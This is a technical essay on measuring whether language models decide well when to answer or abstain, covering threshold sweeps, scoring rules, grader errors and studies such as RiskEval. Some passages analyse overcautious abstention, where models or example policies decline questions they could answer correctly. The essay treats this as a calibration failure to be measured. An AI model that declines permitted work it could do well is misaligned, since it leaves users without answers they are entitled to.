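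Wu and colleagues also check the declined questions. The share of these that the model would have got right at t = 0 should be below t. This check can expose excessive caution, but it can also miss it, because it is again an average. In the table, the overcautious policy declines 50 questions at t = 0.5 and would have got 22 of them (44%) right, so it passes, although it should have answered 30 of the 50.

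Comparing neighbouring thresholds gives a sharper test. If a behaviorally calibrated model answers a question at t = 0.6 but declines it at t = 0.7, then q is at least 0.6 but below 0.7. Across all such questions, its answers at t = 0.6 should therefore be right 60% to 70% of the time. This resembles the binning behind the ECE, except that it groups questions by whether the model answers or declines at each threshold instead of by the confidence it states.

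If the model never answers a question at the higher threshold that it declined at the lower one, and its other answers stay the same, the evaluator can calculate this accuracy from totals alone. With coverage C₁ and selective accuracy A₁ at the lower threshold, and C₂ and A₂ at the higher one, the accuracy in the band between them is

(C₁A₁ − C₂A₂)/(C₁ − C₂).

In the example with 82 right answers, suppose the model answers only the 80 strong questions at t = 0.9. It should be right on 75% to 90% of the 20 questions it drops between t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. The formula gives an accuracy of (0.82 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.3, which is far below that range, so the test reveals a problem that selective accuracy missed. An accuracy below the range means the model kept answering for too long as t rose, and an accuracy above it means the model stopped answering too early.

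The band test can also miss miscalibration, because it averages within each band. The overcautious policy in the table drops 50 questions between t = 0 and t = 0.5, and their 44% accuracy falls inside that band. If the evaluator adds a threshold of 0.1, the policy fails, because all 50 questions now fall in the band from 0 to 0.1 and 44% is above it. The evaluator also has to check that the model's accuracy on the questions it still answers at the highest threshold is at least that threshold, and separately count any questions it declines at a lower threshold but answers at a higher one.

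### The 2026 test of four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues ran their sweep in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in five versions, once alone and once with the rule for each of the four thresholds. They collected two responses to each version, or 43,260 per model, and used GPT-4.1 to grade them. The experiment cost $2,778.56.

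The table gives their results for error penalties of 0 (where the score is accuracy) and 1 (where t = 0.5). The last column adds a consistency check, in which the model abstains if it judges its two responses inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty 1, no rule | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
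| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no rule to follow, the models abstained at different rates. At a penalty of 1, the score is the share right minus the share wrong, so the abstention rate can be calculated from the first and third columns. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% of questions, GPT-5 on 7%, Grok 4 on 4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%. When the instructions told Claude Opus 4.5 to guess, its accuracy rose by 9 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate, it correctly answered roughly a quarter of the questions it had previously declined, so declining them had been reasonable for any threshold above roughly 25%.

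Stating the rule at t = 0.5 improved all four scores. GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Without a rule, it got 49% right and 44% wrong. With the rule, it probably got no more than 50% right, since that was its accuracy when it had to guess, so its share of wrong answers must have fallen to about 32% or less. Answering everything with 50% accuracy would have given it a score of 0. Gemini 3 Pro gained much less from the rule, but with an accuracy of 71% it could score 0.42 at this threshold by answering everything.

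Kalai and colleagues report that abstention increased with t "in all cases but one". The increase was much too small, however. The negative scores mentioned earlier, at penalties of 3 and 9, came from tests with the rule stated and no consistency check. They mean that each model got more than a quarter of its answers wrong at t = 0.75 and more than a tenth wrong at t = 0.9.

The consistency check gives further evidence that the models choose badly when to answer, this time at t = 0.5. If two answers to a question contradict each other, at most one can be right, so answers to such questions are right at most half the time. A behaviorally calibrated model would have no reason to answer them at t = 0.5 or above. Yet abstaining on inconsistent pairs raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models gained too. All four had therefore been answering questions they should have declined,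 and a second sample from the same model was enough to identify many of them. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using the check alone gave higher scores (0.28 and 0.52) than using the rule alone.

Kalai and colleagues designed the experiment to find out whether stating the rule makes developers more likely to adopt such a check. Without a rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With the rule, the check improved the scores at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two responses, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

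*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations* cautions that this isn't a controlled comparison between models, since the experiments used default settings and didn't adjust for cost. It's also not entirely clear which OpenAI model was tested. The paper lists GPT-5, but the published instructions for reproducing its experiments list GPT-5.2, with the same total cost.

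All four models date from 2025, so the scores don't describe the frontier models of late 2026. In the newer sweep, He and colleagues tested much smaller Qwen3 models that they had trained themselves. One of these, trained with a reward only for correct answers, barely changed its behavior as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

### How many answers a high threshold needs

Results become less certain as the threshold rises, because a few errors then decide the score. Suppose a model is exactly on the threshold, so that each of its answers is right with probability t. On the error-penalty scale its average score per answer is 0. A right answer and a wrong one differ by 1 + L = 1/(1 − t) points, so the standard deviation of a single answer's score is

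√(t(1 − t))/(1 − t) = √(t/(1 − t)) = √L.

For n independent answers, the standard error of the average is √(L/n). The number of answers needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to the penalty. A standard error of 0.1 points takes 100 answers at t = 0.5, 900 at t = 0.9 and 1,900 at t = 0.95.

A good model also answers fewer questions as t rises. OpenAI expects a benchmark of 4,326 questions to have relatively low variance, and it does for plain accuracy, where the standard error is at most 0.8 percentage points. But if a model answers only a tenth of the questions at t = 0.95, and 95% of those 433 answers are right, the result depends on about 22 errors.

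The band test needs even more questions, because it counts only those that the model drops between two thresholds. With 100 questions in the band from 0.6 to 0.7, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the uncertainty is wider than the band. With 1,000 questions, it is about 3 points. Narrow bands are therefore useful only in a large test, and smaller tests need wider bands, which show less detail.

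Repeated responses to one question aren't independent, so an evaluator who treats them as separate questions will underestimate the uncertainty. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, avoids this if it draws questions together with all their responses.

### When the grader is wrong

Marking a right answer as wrong lowers the total by 1 + L points, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The drop is 2 points at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, and 20 at t = 0.95, so even a low rate of grading errors can reverse a result at the highest thresholds.

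Some of these errors come from the reference answers. An unofficial summary, *SimpleQA: Benchmark Exposing LLM Hallucinations on Facts*, puts the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%. Suppose a model is right on 92% of the questions it answers at t = 0.9, but 3% of its right answers conflict with a faulty reference. Its measured accuracy is 89.2%, and its score per answer changes from +0.20 to −0.08, so it appears to fail a threshold it meets. With the same share of faulty references, a model that never made a mistake would score only 0.40 per answer at t = 0.95 and fall below zero at any threshold above 0.97.

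Errors at this rate can't easily explain the negative scores of the four frontier models at t = 0.75. A model that truly met the threshold would appear to miss it only if its real accuracy was between 75% and about 77%, and all four are unlikely to have been in that range. At t = 0.9 the range runs from 90% to about 93%, where a cautious model could more plausibly be. Faulty reference answers may also affect the scores more than their overall rate suggests. As t rises, a model drops the questions it is unsure of, but it has no reason to drop those it confidently answers correctly and is marked wrong on because the reference is faulty. These make up a growing share of its apparent mistakes.

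Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges also make the opposite mistake, sometimes accepting long responses that are wrong, even in mathematics. At t = 0.9, each such mistake adds 10 points to the total. The two kinds of error cancel out only if they are equal in number. When a model is right nine times out of ten, the grader has nine times as many chances to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one, so equal error rates make the model look worse than it is.

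There are few apparent errors at high thresholds, so an evaluator can feasibly check them by hand. The evaluator should also check a sample of the answers marked right, because correcting the apparent errors alone can only raise the model's score.

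## The confidence level implied by a model's choices

A threshold sweep shows whether the model answers or declines each question at every stated threshold. If the model answers up to some threshold and declines at all higher ones, the highest threshold at which it still answers is its implied confidence, c. A model that answers a question at 0, 0.5 and 0.75 but declines it at 0.9 acts as if its answer had a 75% to 90% chance of being right, although it never states a number. More closely spaced thresholds would narrow this range.

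### When a single cutoff exists

The definition works only if the choices are nested, meaning that if the model answers a question at one threshold, it also answers it at every lower one. Question D in the table breaks this condition.

| Question | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | answers | answers | declines | 0.75 to 0.9 |
| B | declines | declines | declines | below 0.5 |
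| C | answers | answers | answers | 0.9 or higher |
| D | declines | answers | declines | none |

The highest threshold at which the model answers D is 0.75, but it declines D at 0.5, as if its chance of being right were below 50%, so no single confidence level is consistent with both choices.

On the abstention-reward scale, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. The model declined to answer D at t = 0.5 but answered it at t = 0.75. If its answer is right, these choices earn 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while the reverse would have earned 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. If its answer is wrong, the original and reversed choices earn 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. Reversing the choices gains 0.25 either way, so no estimate of the chance of being right can justify the original pattern.

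This argument assumes that the model would give the same answer, with the same chance of being right, at both thresholds. But a demand for 90% confidence might prompt the model to reason longer and check its work. It could then sensibly decline at 0.5, where it has only a quick guess, and answer at 0.9. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold could change a model's beliefs in this way.

Moon tested the nesting condition on 12 versions of four small open models, using 1,000 short factual questions and five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The versions broke the condition on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, averaging 13.5%. The average fell to 2.0% in a test that added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". But that test used three thresholds instead of five, which leaves fewer opportunities for a violation. A model that decided by coin flips would break the condition on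 81% of questions with five thresholds and on 50% with three. The added instruction also made the models decline more than 90% of the questions on average, and a model that always declines can't break the condition.

The count also depends on what the grader treats as an abstention. When Moon counted only replies whose first sentence contained an abstention phrase, the rates for the three versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose to between 32% and 54%. Those for the other nine versions fell to 2.3% or less.

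### How random sampling blurs the cutoff

Moon's main test used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so makes the same choice every time. Moon also sampled five responses from each of four models to each of 100 questions at t = 0.75. Depending on the model, it made the same choice in all five responses on only 45% to 82% of the questions.

With sampling, the model answers a question with some probability at each threshold, so the sharp cutoff becomes a gradual curve. Suppose this probability is 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at four rising thresholds. Although it falls at every step, a sweep that takes one response at each threshold would break the nesting condition 23% of the time by chance. An evaluator testing a sampling model therefore needs repeated responses at each threshold, and should check that the probability of answering never rises with the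 threshold.

One way to reduce the curve to a single number is to find the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses logistic regression to estimate this threshold for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When the model's separately measured confidence was 80%, the threshold was about 53.5%, so the model was more cautious than its measured confidence warranted. Another option is the area under the curve, which is the average cutoff if the cutoff varies randomly between attempts.

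### From threshold scores to the Brier score

Implied confidence, c, is exactly related to the Brier score. On the balanced-stakes scale, a model's total over all thresholds is yc − c²/2 = ½[y − (y − c)²], where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term gives the Brier score and measures how far the model falls short of perfect foresight.

With perfect foresight, a model would answer at every threshold if its answer is right and at none if it is wrong. Summed over all thresholds from 0 to 1, that policy earns ½ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or y/2. A model with cutoff c falls short of it in one of two ways. If the answer is right, the model misses the 1 − t points available at each threshold between c and 1:

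∫ (1 − t) dt from c to 1 = (1 − c)²/2.

If the answer is wrong, the model loses t points at every threshold from 0 to c:

∫ t dt from 0 to c = c²/2.

Both shortfalls equal (y − c)²/2. The square arises because the loss from a bad choice grows in proportion to the distance between the threshold and the outcome, so the total loss is the area of a triangle. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) evaluates the same two integrals with each loss doubled and obtains the Brier score of an ordinary forecast.

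If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected total is

qc − c²/2 = ½[q² − (q − c)²],

which is highest when c = q. A cutoff that is 0.2 too high costs the same 0.02 points as one that is 0.2 too low.

A real sweep has a limited number of thresholds, so the average score usually matches the formula only approximately. The match is exact for ten thresholds at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A model that answers at the first seven of these has an average score of 0.7y − 0.245, which is what the formula gives for c = 0.7. With thresholds at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, answering at the first seven gives 0.7y − 0.21, which is 0.035 too high.

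Sampling lowers the expected total further. If the probability of answering falls from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises, the model in effect draws its cutoff at random. Its expected total is then that of a fixed cutoff at the average, minus half the variance of the random cutoff, assuming the answer itself doesn't change between attempts. For a cutoff spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is about 0.007 points, a third of the loss from a fixed cutoff that is 0.2 off.

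### What the unscaled penalty changes

Kalai and colleagues' original penalty of t/(1 − t) favours the same choices as the balanced scale, but the total over all thresholds is different. A right answer, worth 1 point at each threshold, earns c. A wrong one earns

−∫ t/(1 − t) dt from 0 to c = c + ln(1 − c),

which is never above zero. Both cases fit the formula c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c).

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives this score for stated confidence, assuming that a program answers whenever the stated confidence reaches the threshold. The same algebra applies to a model's own cutoffs. For a cutoff c and a probability q that the answer is correct, the expected score is c + (1 − q) ln(1 − c). Its slope, 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − c), is zero when c = q. The best cutoff is therefore the same as before, but missing it reduces the expected score by a different amount, as the expected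 totals for an answer with q = 0.6 show.

| Implied confidence c | Balanced stakes | Unscaled penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.233 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.156 |
| 0.99 | 0.104 | −0.852 |
| 0.9999 | 0.100 | −2.684 |

A cutoff that is 0.2 too high now lowers the score about twice as much as one that is 0.2 too low. The score also has no lower bound as c approaches 1, so Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, which limits the loss from a wrong answer to 8.2 points. A cap of 0.99 would limit it to 3.6. If a model often gives wrong answers with near-certainty, its average score can depend heavily on the cap.

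Their results show that a few wrong answers stated with near-certainty can lower a model's score considerably. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had nearly the same expected calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 and the Mistral model −1.26, because Llama 3.3 stated a confidence close to 1 for more of its wrong answers.

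### Why many scores favour the same cutoff

The unscaled penalty gives y − t divided by 1 − t, so it amounts to the balanced scale with a weight of 1/(1 − t) on each threshold. Other weights are possible, and c = q remains the best cutoff as long as they are positive. Raising the cutoff slightly above c means answering at one more threshold, and this changes the expected total in proportion to

(weight at c) × (q − c).

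The change is a gain when c is below q and a loss when c is above q. The weight affects the size of the change but not its sign.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. In 1989, Schervish showed that, under technical conditions, proper scoring rules for yes-or-no outcomes are weighted averages of scores at single thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a rule is strictly proper if the weights are positive almost everywhere. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version of the result to 1966 and explains that the conditions exclude rules with infinite losses whatever the forecast, and rules that jump to infinity at 0 or 1.

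The table gives the loss relative to perfect foresight for three weightings.

| Weight on threshold t | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − c)²/2 | c²/2 | Half the Brier score |
| 1/(1 − t) | 1 − c | −c − ln(1 − c) | Unscaled penalty |
| 1/[t(1 − t)] | −ln c | −ln(1 − c) | Log score |

The log score puts the most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, while the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Wu, Liu and colleagues use both weightings to build training rewards for stated confidence. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a family that includes these weightings, in which two parameters determine which thresholds count most.

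Savage had reached an equivalent result in a different way in 1971. With equal weights, a model whose cutoffs are all correct (c = q) scores q²/2 on average, which is an upward-bending curve in q. A model that keeps its cutoff at c while q varies scores qc − c²/2 on average, which is a straight line in q. The line touches the curve at q = c and lies below it everywhere else, so any cutoff other than q gives a lower average score.

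Subject to technical conditions, any upward-bending curve defines a proper scoring rule through its tangent lines. The curve's second derivative at each point is the weight on the threshold at that point, which connects Savage's result with Schervish's. The second derivative of q²/2 is 1 everywhere. The curve for the unscaled penalty is q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and its second derivative is 1/(1 − q).

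Strictly proper rules all have the same best cutoff but can rank two imperfect models differently. In an example from Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, two models each give one right and one wrong answer. The first has a confidence of 0.999 in both answers and the second 0.001 in both. The models have the same Brier score and the same log score, but on the unscaled penalty the first averages −2.45 and the second just above 0. An evaluator who reports only one average is therefore also choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

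Sweeps that cover only part of the range also lose some information. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that averaging over a limited range of thresholds gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper. If a sweep stops at 0.9, a model with q = 0.95 gets the same score whether its cutoff is 0.91 or 0.999.

### Calibration of a number the model never states

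If a model's choices are nested, every question has an implied confidence, and behavioral calibration is ordinary calibration of that confidence. Of the answers with an implied confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. The band test checks this, because the questions that a model answers at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7 are those with an implied confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

The model that abstained too rarely in the 100-question example fails this test. Its implied confidence on the 30 middling questions was at least 0.75, but only 60% of its answers to them were right.

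The definition of behavioral calibration is stricter than this test, however, because it requires c to equal q on each question. A model must therefore distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from those it is not, as well as be calibrated overall. Suppose a model has an implied confidence of 0.695, its overall accuracy, on all 100 questions. It is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but at t = 0.5 it answers the 20 questions on which it has only a 20% chance of being correct. Averaged over all thresholds, it earns 0.24 points per question, compared with 0.28 for the ideal policy.

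A model's choices can diverge from its other confidence signals in two ways. First, the confidence implied by its choices may differ from the reported or token-level number. If a model states 80% confidence in an answer but gives it only at thresholds up to 0.5, its implied confidence is 0.5. Which number is better depends on how often such answers are right. Second, the model may abstain at one threshold but answer at a higher one, in which case its choices imply no single confidence level to compare with the stated 80%.

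*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) measures agreement with a quantity called policy consistency, the share of a model's choices that match what its stated confidence prescribes. When the choices are nested and the thresholds are evenly spaced and close together, this has a simple interpretation. A stated confidence s and an implied confidence c prescribe different choices only at thresholds between them, so policy consistency on that question is

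1 − |s − c|.

In the example, it is 70%. That paper varies the penalty instead of spacing the thresholds evenly, so its figures don't convert directly into a gap. Policy consistency is also defined when choices aren't nested, and you can't tell from a low value alone which kind of divergence caused it.

### What abstention rates cannot show

He et al. build what they call an implicit confidence profile from the changes in a model's overall abstention rate as t rises. They say explicitly that the profile doesn't assume a confidence for each question. If a model declines 30% of questions at t = 0.6 and 45% at t = 0.7, the difference is 15%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that 15% of the questions have an implied confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. The profile of their larger model was slightly more spread out than the stated confidences of a model trained to report them, with standard deviations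 of 0.234 and 0.213.

This caution is needed because the same rates can come from very different choices. Suppose two models have identical profiles, each answering 60 of 100 questions at t = 0.5 and 40 at t = 0.75. The first model's 40 are all among its 60, so its choices are nested. The second model's 40 are exactly the questions it declined at t = 0.5, so it breaks the nesting condition on all of them.

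Reversals can also partly cancel out in real models' totals. On 500 of Moon's questions, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 80% at t = 0.5 and 68% at t = 0.9. This 12-point drop is in the wrong direction, but it gives little idea of how often individual choices were inconsistent. Across the five thresholds, the model broke the nesting condition on 40% of all 1,000 questions.

Even when the choices are nested, a profile doesn't show how confident the model is on each question. Two models that each get half of the questions right have the same profile if one has a cutoff of 0.9 on the questions it gets right and 0.2 on those it gets wrong, and the other has these cutoffs reversed.

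When responses are sampled, a smooth curve for a whole test can also hide what happens on each question. Suppose the overall probability of answering falls steadily from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. Each question might have its own sharp cutoff, with the cutoffs spread evenly over the range. Or the model might answer every question with probability 1 − t, in which case its choices carry no information about which answers are right. He and colleagues ran a fine-grained sweep of thresholds on 60 mathematics problems and reported rates pooled over all the problems. Their 1,024 responses to each problem at each threshold would be enough to plot a separate curve for every problem and distinguish these possibilities.

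## When choices and stated probabilities disagree

When a model states a probability and also chooses whether to answer, an evaluator can check the probabilities against an answer key to test ordinary calibration, or check the choices against the key to test behavioral calibration. The evaluator can also compare the choices with the stated probabilities. This needs no answer key because it tests only whether the two agree.

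On a single question, the three comparisons are whether the stated confidence s equals the correctness probability q, whether the implied confidence c equals q, and whether c equals s. If two of these equalities hold, so does the third, so a model can't fail exactly one comparison. The table shows an ideal model first, then the three ways a model can pass exactly one. It uses the earlier set of 100 questions (50 with q = 0.95, 30 with q = 0.6 and 20 with q = 0.2), with points on the error-penalty scale.

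| Stated number | Choices | Calibration error of the number | Points at t = 0.75 | Policy consistency at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | Answers if q is above t | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| q | Answers everything | 0 | −22 | 50% |
| Always 95% | Answers if q is above t | 0.255 | 40 | 50% |
| Always 95% | Answers if 0.95 is above t | 0.255 | −22 | 100% |

Policy consistency is the share of choices that match the stated probability. It is the same for the model that states perfect probabilities but doesn't use them to decide when to answer and the model that abstains perfectly but always states 95%. It is 100% for a model that is overconfident in both its stated probabilities and its choices. Agreement between choices and stated probabilities is therefore worth little until an evaluator has checked at least one of them against the truth.

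The rule that two matches imply the third holds for individual questions but not for averages. A model with 69.5% overall accuracy that states 69.5% on every question is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. Even if its choices are also ideal, they conflict with its stated probability at t = 0.75, because it answers 50 questions although 69.5% is below the threshold.

### The RiskEval experiment

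*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* describes RiskEval, an experiment in which researchers recorded whether ten models answered or abstained and how confident they said they were. The prompt gave points on the error-penalty scale and asked for a numerical confidence. The penalty L went up to 100, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.99. The prompt did not state the threshold, so a model that failed to abstain may not have worked out the rule.

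The questions came from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions that most models get wrong, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K contains much easier grade-school math problems. The researchers used all of GPQA Diamond and a fixed set of 128 questions from each of the other two. One model call extracted the answer and confidence from each response, and another graded the answer.

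Besides policy consistency, which checks each choice against the rule "answer if s is at least t", the researchers measured regret, which is how much a mismatch costs if the stated number is correct. Answering then has an expected score of (1 + L)(s − t) and abstaining scores 0, so a choice that breaks the rule loses (1 + L) × |s − t|. Dividing by 1 + L keeps the largest penalties from dominating:

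normalized regret = average of |s − t| over all questions, counting 0 where choice and number agree.

In the table of invented models, the one that states q and answers everything has a normalized regret of 0.155 at t = 0.75, which matches the actual loss from its choices. The model that always states 95% but chooses perfectly has a regret of 0.10, although its choices lose nothing. The model that is overconfident in both respects has a regret of 0, although it loses 0.155 per question.

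Across all three benchmarks, the ten models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence barely moved either, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Almost nothing changed when the researchers used a second version of the prompt, which told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough.

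Policy consistency on HLE and GPQA Diamond was high for penalties up to 5 and fell abruptly at penalties of 10 and above. The same drop would occur if the models' behavior didn't change, though the paper describes it as a transition into unstable behavior. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.83 at a penalty of 5 and 0.91 at a penalty of 10, and five of the ten models had an average stated confidence on HLE between those values. A model that answers every question and usually states 88% confidence follows the rule at the lower threshold and breaks it at the higher one.

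The next table gives the HLE results, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. RiskEval's scores are points divided by 1 + L, which puts them on the balanced-stakes scale, where an abstention earns 0. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had applied the optimal rule to the model's stated probabilities.

| Model | Calibration error | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score, own choices | Score, rule applied |
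|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.499 | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.726 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
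| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.741 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.474 | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.816 | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

### Did the models have better information than they used?

The paper concludes that models often "know" they might be wrong but don't act on it, and it cites the gains in the last column as evidence that the stated probabilities were useful. The gains are large, from 0.31 to 0.69 points per question. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85, and even when the program applies the rule, all ten models score below the zero they would get by abstaining on every question.

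GPT-5-nano gains the most because its average stated confidence, about 51%, is so far below the threshold that the rule makes it decline nearly everything. The gain shows that it should have answered far less often, but not that its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On HLE, the models were overconfident in both their stated confidence and their choices to answer, and more so in their choices.

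Normalized regret is misleading here. Qwen3-Next-Think has the lowest regret, 0.025, and one of the worse scores. Its choices conflicted with its stated confidence on about half the questions, but on those questions its confidence was only about 5 percentage points from the threshold on average. Its stated confidence averaged 93.5%, nearly high enough to justify its answers, even though most of them were wrong. GPT-5-nano has the highest regret, although following its stated confidence would have hurt its score less than following any other model's would have hurt that model's score.

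GPQA Diamond is a better test of the paper's stronger claim, because some models' stated probabilities were well calibrated there. At penalties of 10 and above, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think all had calibration errors below 0.1. Yet their choices matched their stated probabilities on only 42%, 16%, 0.5% and 16% of questions, respectively. GPT-5-nano's stated probabilities averaged 67.5%, but it answered almost every question at thresholds above 90%. This is close to the behavior of the invented model, whose stated probabilities are good but have no effect on whether it answers.

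GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on GPQA Diamond also ranked its answers usefully. RiskEval measures this with the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the average accuracy as an evaluator discards more and more of the least confident answers. Over all penalties, the area was 0.83. If the stated confidence had been uninformative, the area would have been about equal to the model's overall accuracy. That accuracy can't have been much above 0.77, because the model's average confidence was 0.68 and its calibration error was 0.09.

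Even so, the scores show little benefit from this information at high penalties. The rule raised GPT-5-mini's score on GPQA Diamond from −0.181 to 0.007, but abstaining every time would have scored 0. The other three well-calibrated models scored between 0.000 and 0.007 under the rule. A right answer earns at most 0.09 at these penalties, so any lead over always abstaining had to be small, but leads this small are weak evidence that the stated probabilities help.

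The paper doesn't compare the rule with a policy based only on the model's overall accuracy, which would answer every question when t is below that accuracy and none when t is above it. That would be a fairer comparison, because any further gain would have to come from how well the stated probabilities separate questions the model is likely to get right from those it isn't.

GSM8K adds little, because its problems are easy enough that answering nearly all of them is sensible. Without the rule, nine of the ten models scored slightly above zero at high penalties. Applying it changed scores by between −0.003 and 0.019. For comparison, correcting one wrong answer among the 128 problems would raise a score by 0.008.

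GPT-5-nano's result on GSM8K shows that a model's choices can be better than its stated probabilities. Its stated confidence averaged about 81%, but it was right roughly 97% of the time, so the rule would have had it decline almost every problem at high penalties. It answered anyway, and its policy consistency was 2%. Its own choices scored 0.005, while the rule applied to its stated probabilities scored 0.002. The difference is tiny, but the low consistency came from stated confidence that was too low.

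RiskEval therefore gives good evidence that, under this prompt, these models didn't adjust their choices to either the penalty or their stated confidence. Results from a few models on GPQA Diamond support the claim that they had better information and failed to use it. The HLE results don't support it, because a program that used the stated confidence to decide when to answer would also have done worse than one that never answered.

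### Stated numbers that predict the model's own choice

In RiskEval, the model stated its confidence and chose whether to answer or abstain in the same response. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used separate calls. A model first answered a question. In a second call, it saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third call, it chose between showing the answer to a user and abstaining. The confidence prompt didn't mention abstention, and the abstention prompt didn't include the rating, so the model couldn't simply copy its earlier judgment.

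The test covered eight model configurations. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode reasoned before answering. All eight took a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and the science questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. The reasoning models also answered difficult questions from HLE and SuperGPQA, another expert test.

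Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the rating predicted two outcomes on the same questions: whether the answer was right, and whether the model later chose to show it. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the choice − AUROC for correctness.

For the four models without reasoning, the gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across eight model-benchmark combinations, with a median of 0.13. The ratings predicted correctness poorly (AUROC 0.53 to 0.65), but they were better at predicting whether the model would answer or abstain. For the reasoning models, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. Using a numerical scale from 0 to 100 gave similar results, as did removing the abstention prompt's warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

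In the models without reasoning, rescaled token probabilities predicted correctness better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80), and their median gap was 0.02.

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong, because even an ideal model can have one. The ideal model in the 100-question example states q exactly and answers only if q is above 0.75, so its stated probability predicts its choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.86, because even an exact probability can't predict every outcome. The gap is therefore 0.14, about the same as Kumaran's medians.

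Kumaran recognizes this and runs a further test on the models without reasoning. He uses a regression to remove the part of each rating that token probability can predict, then checks what the remainder predicts. If the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the model's choice nor its correctness. The remainder predicted the choice in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran concludes that the rating contains a component tied to the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

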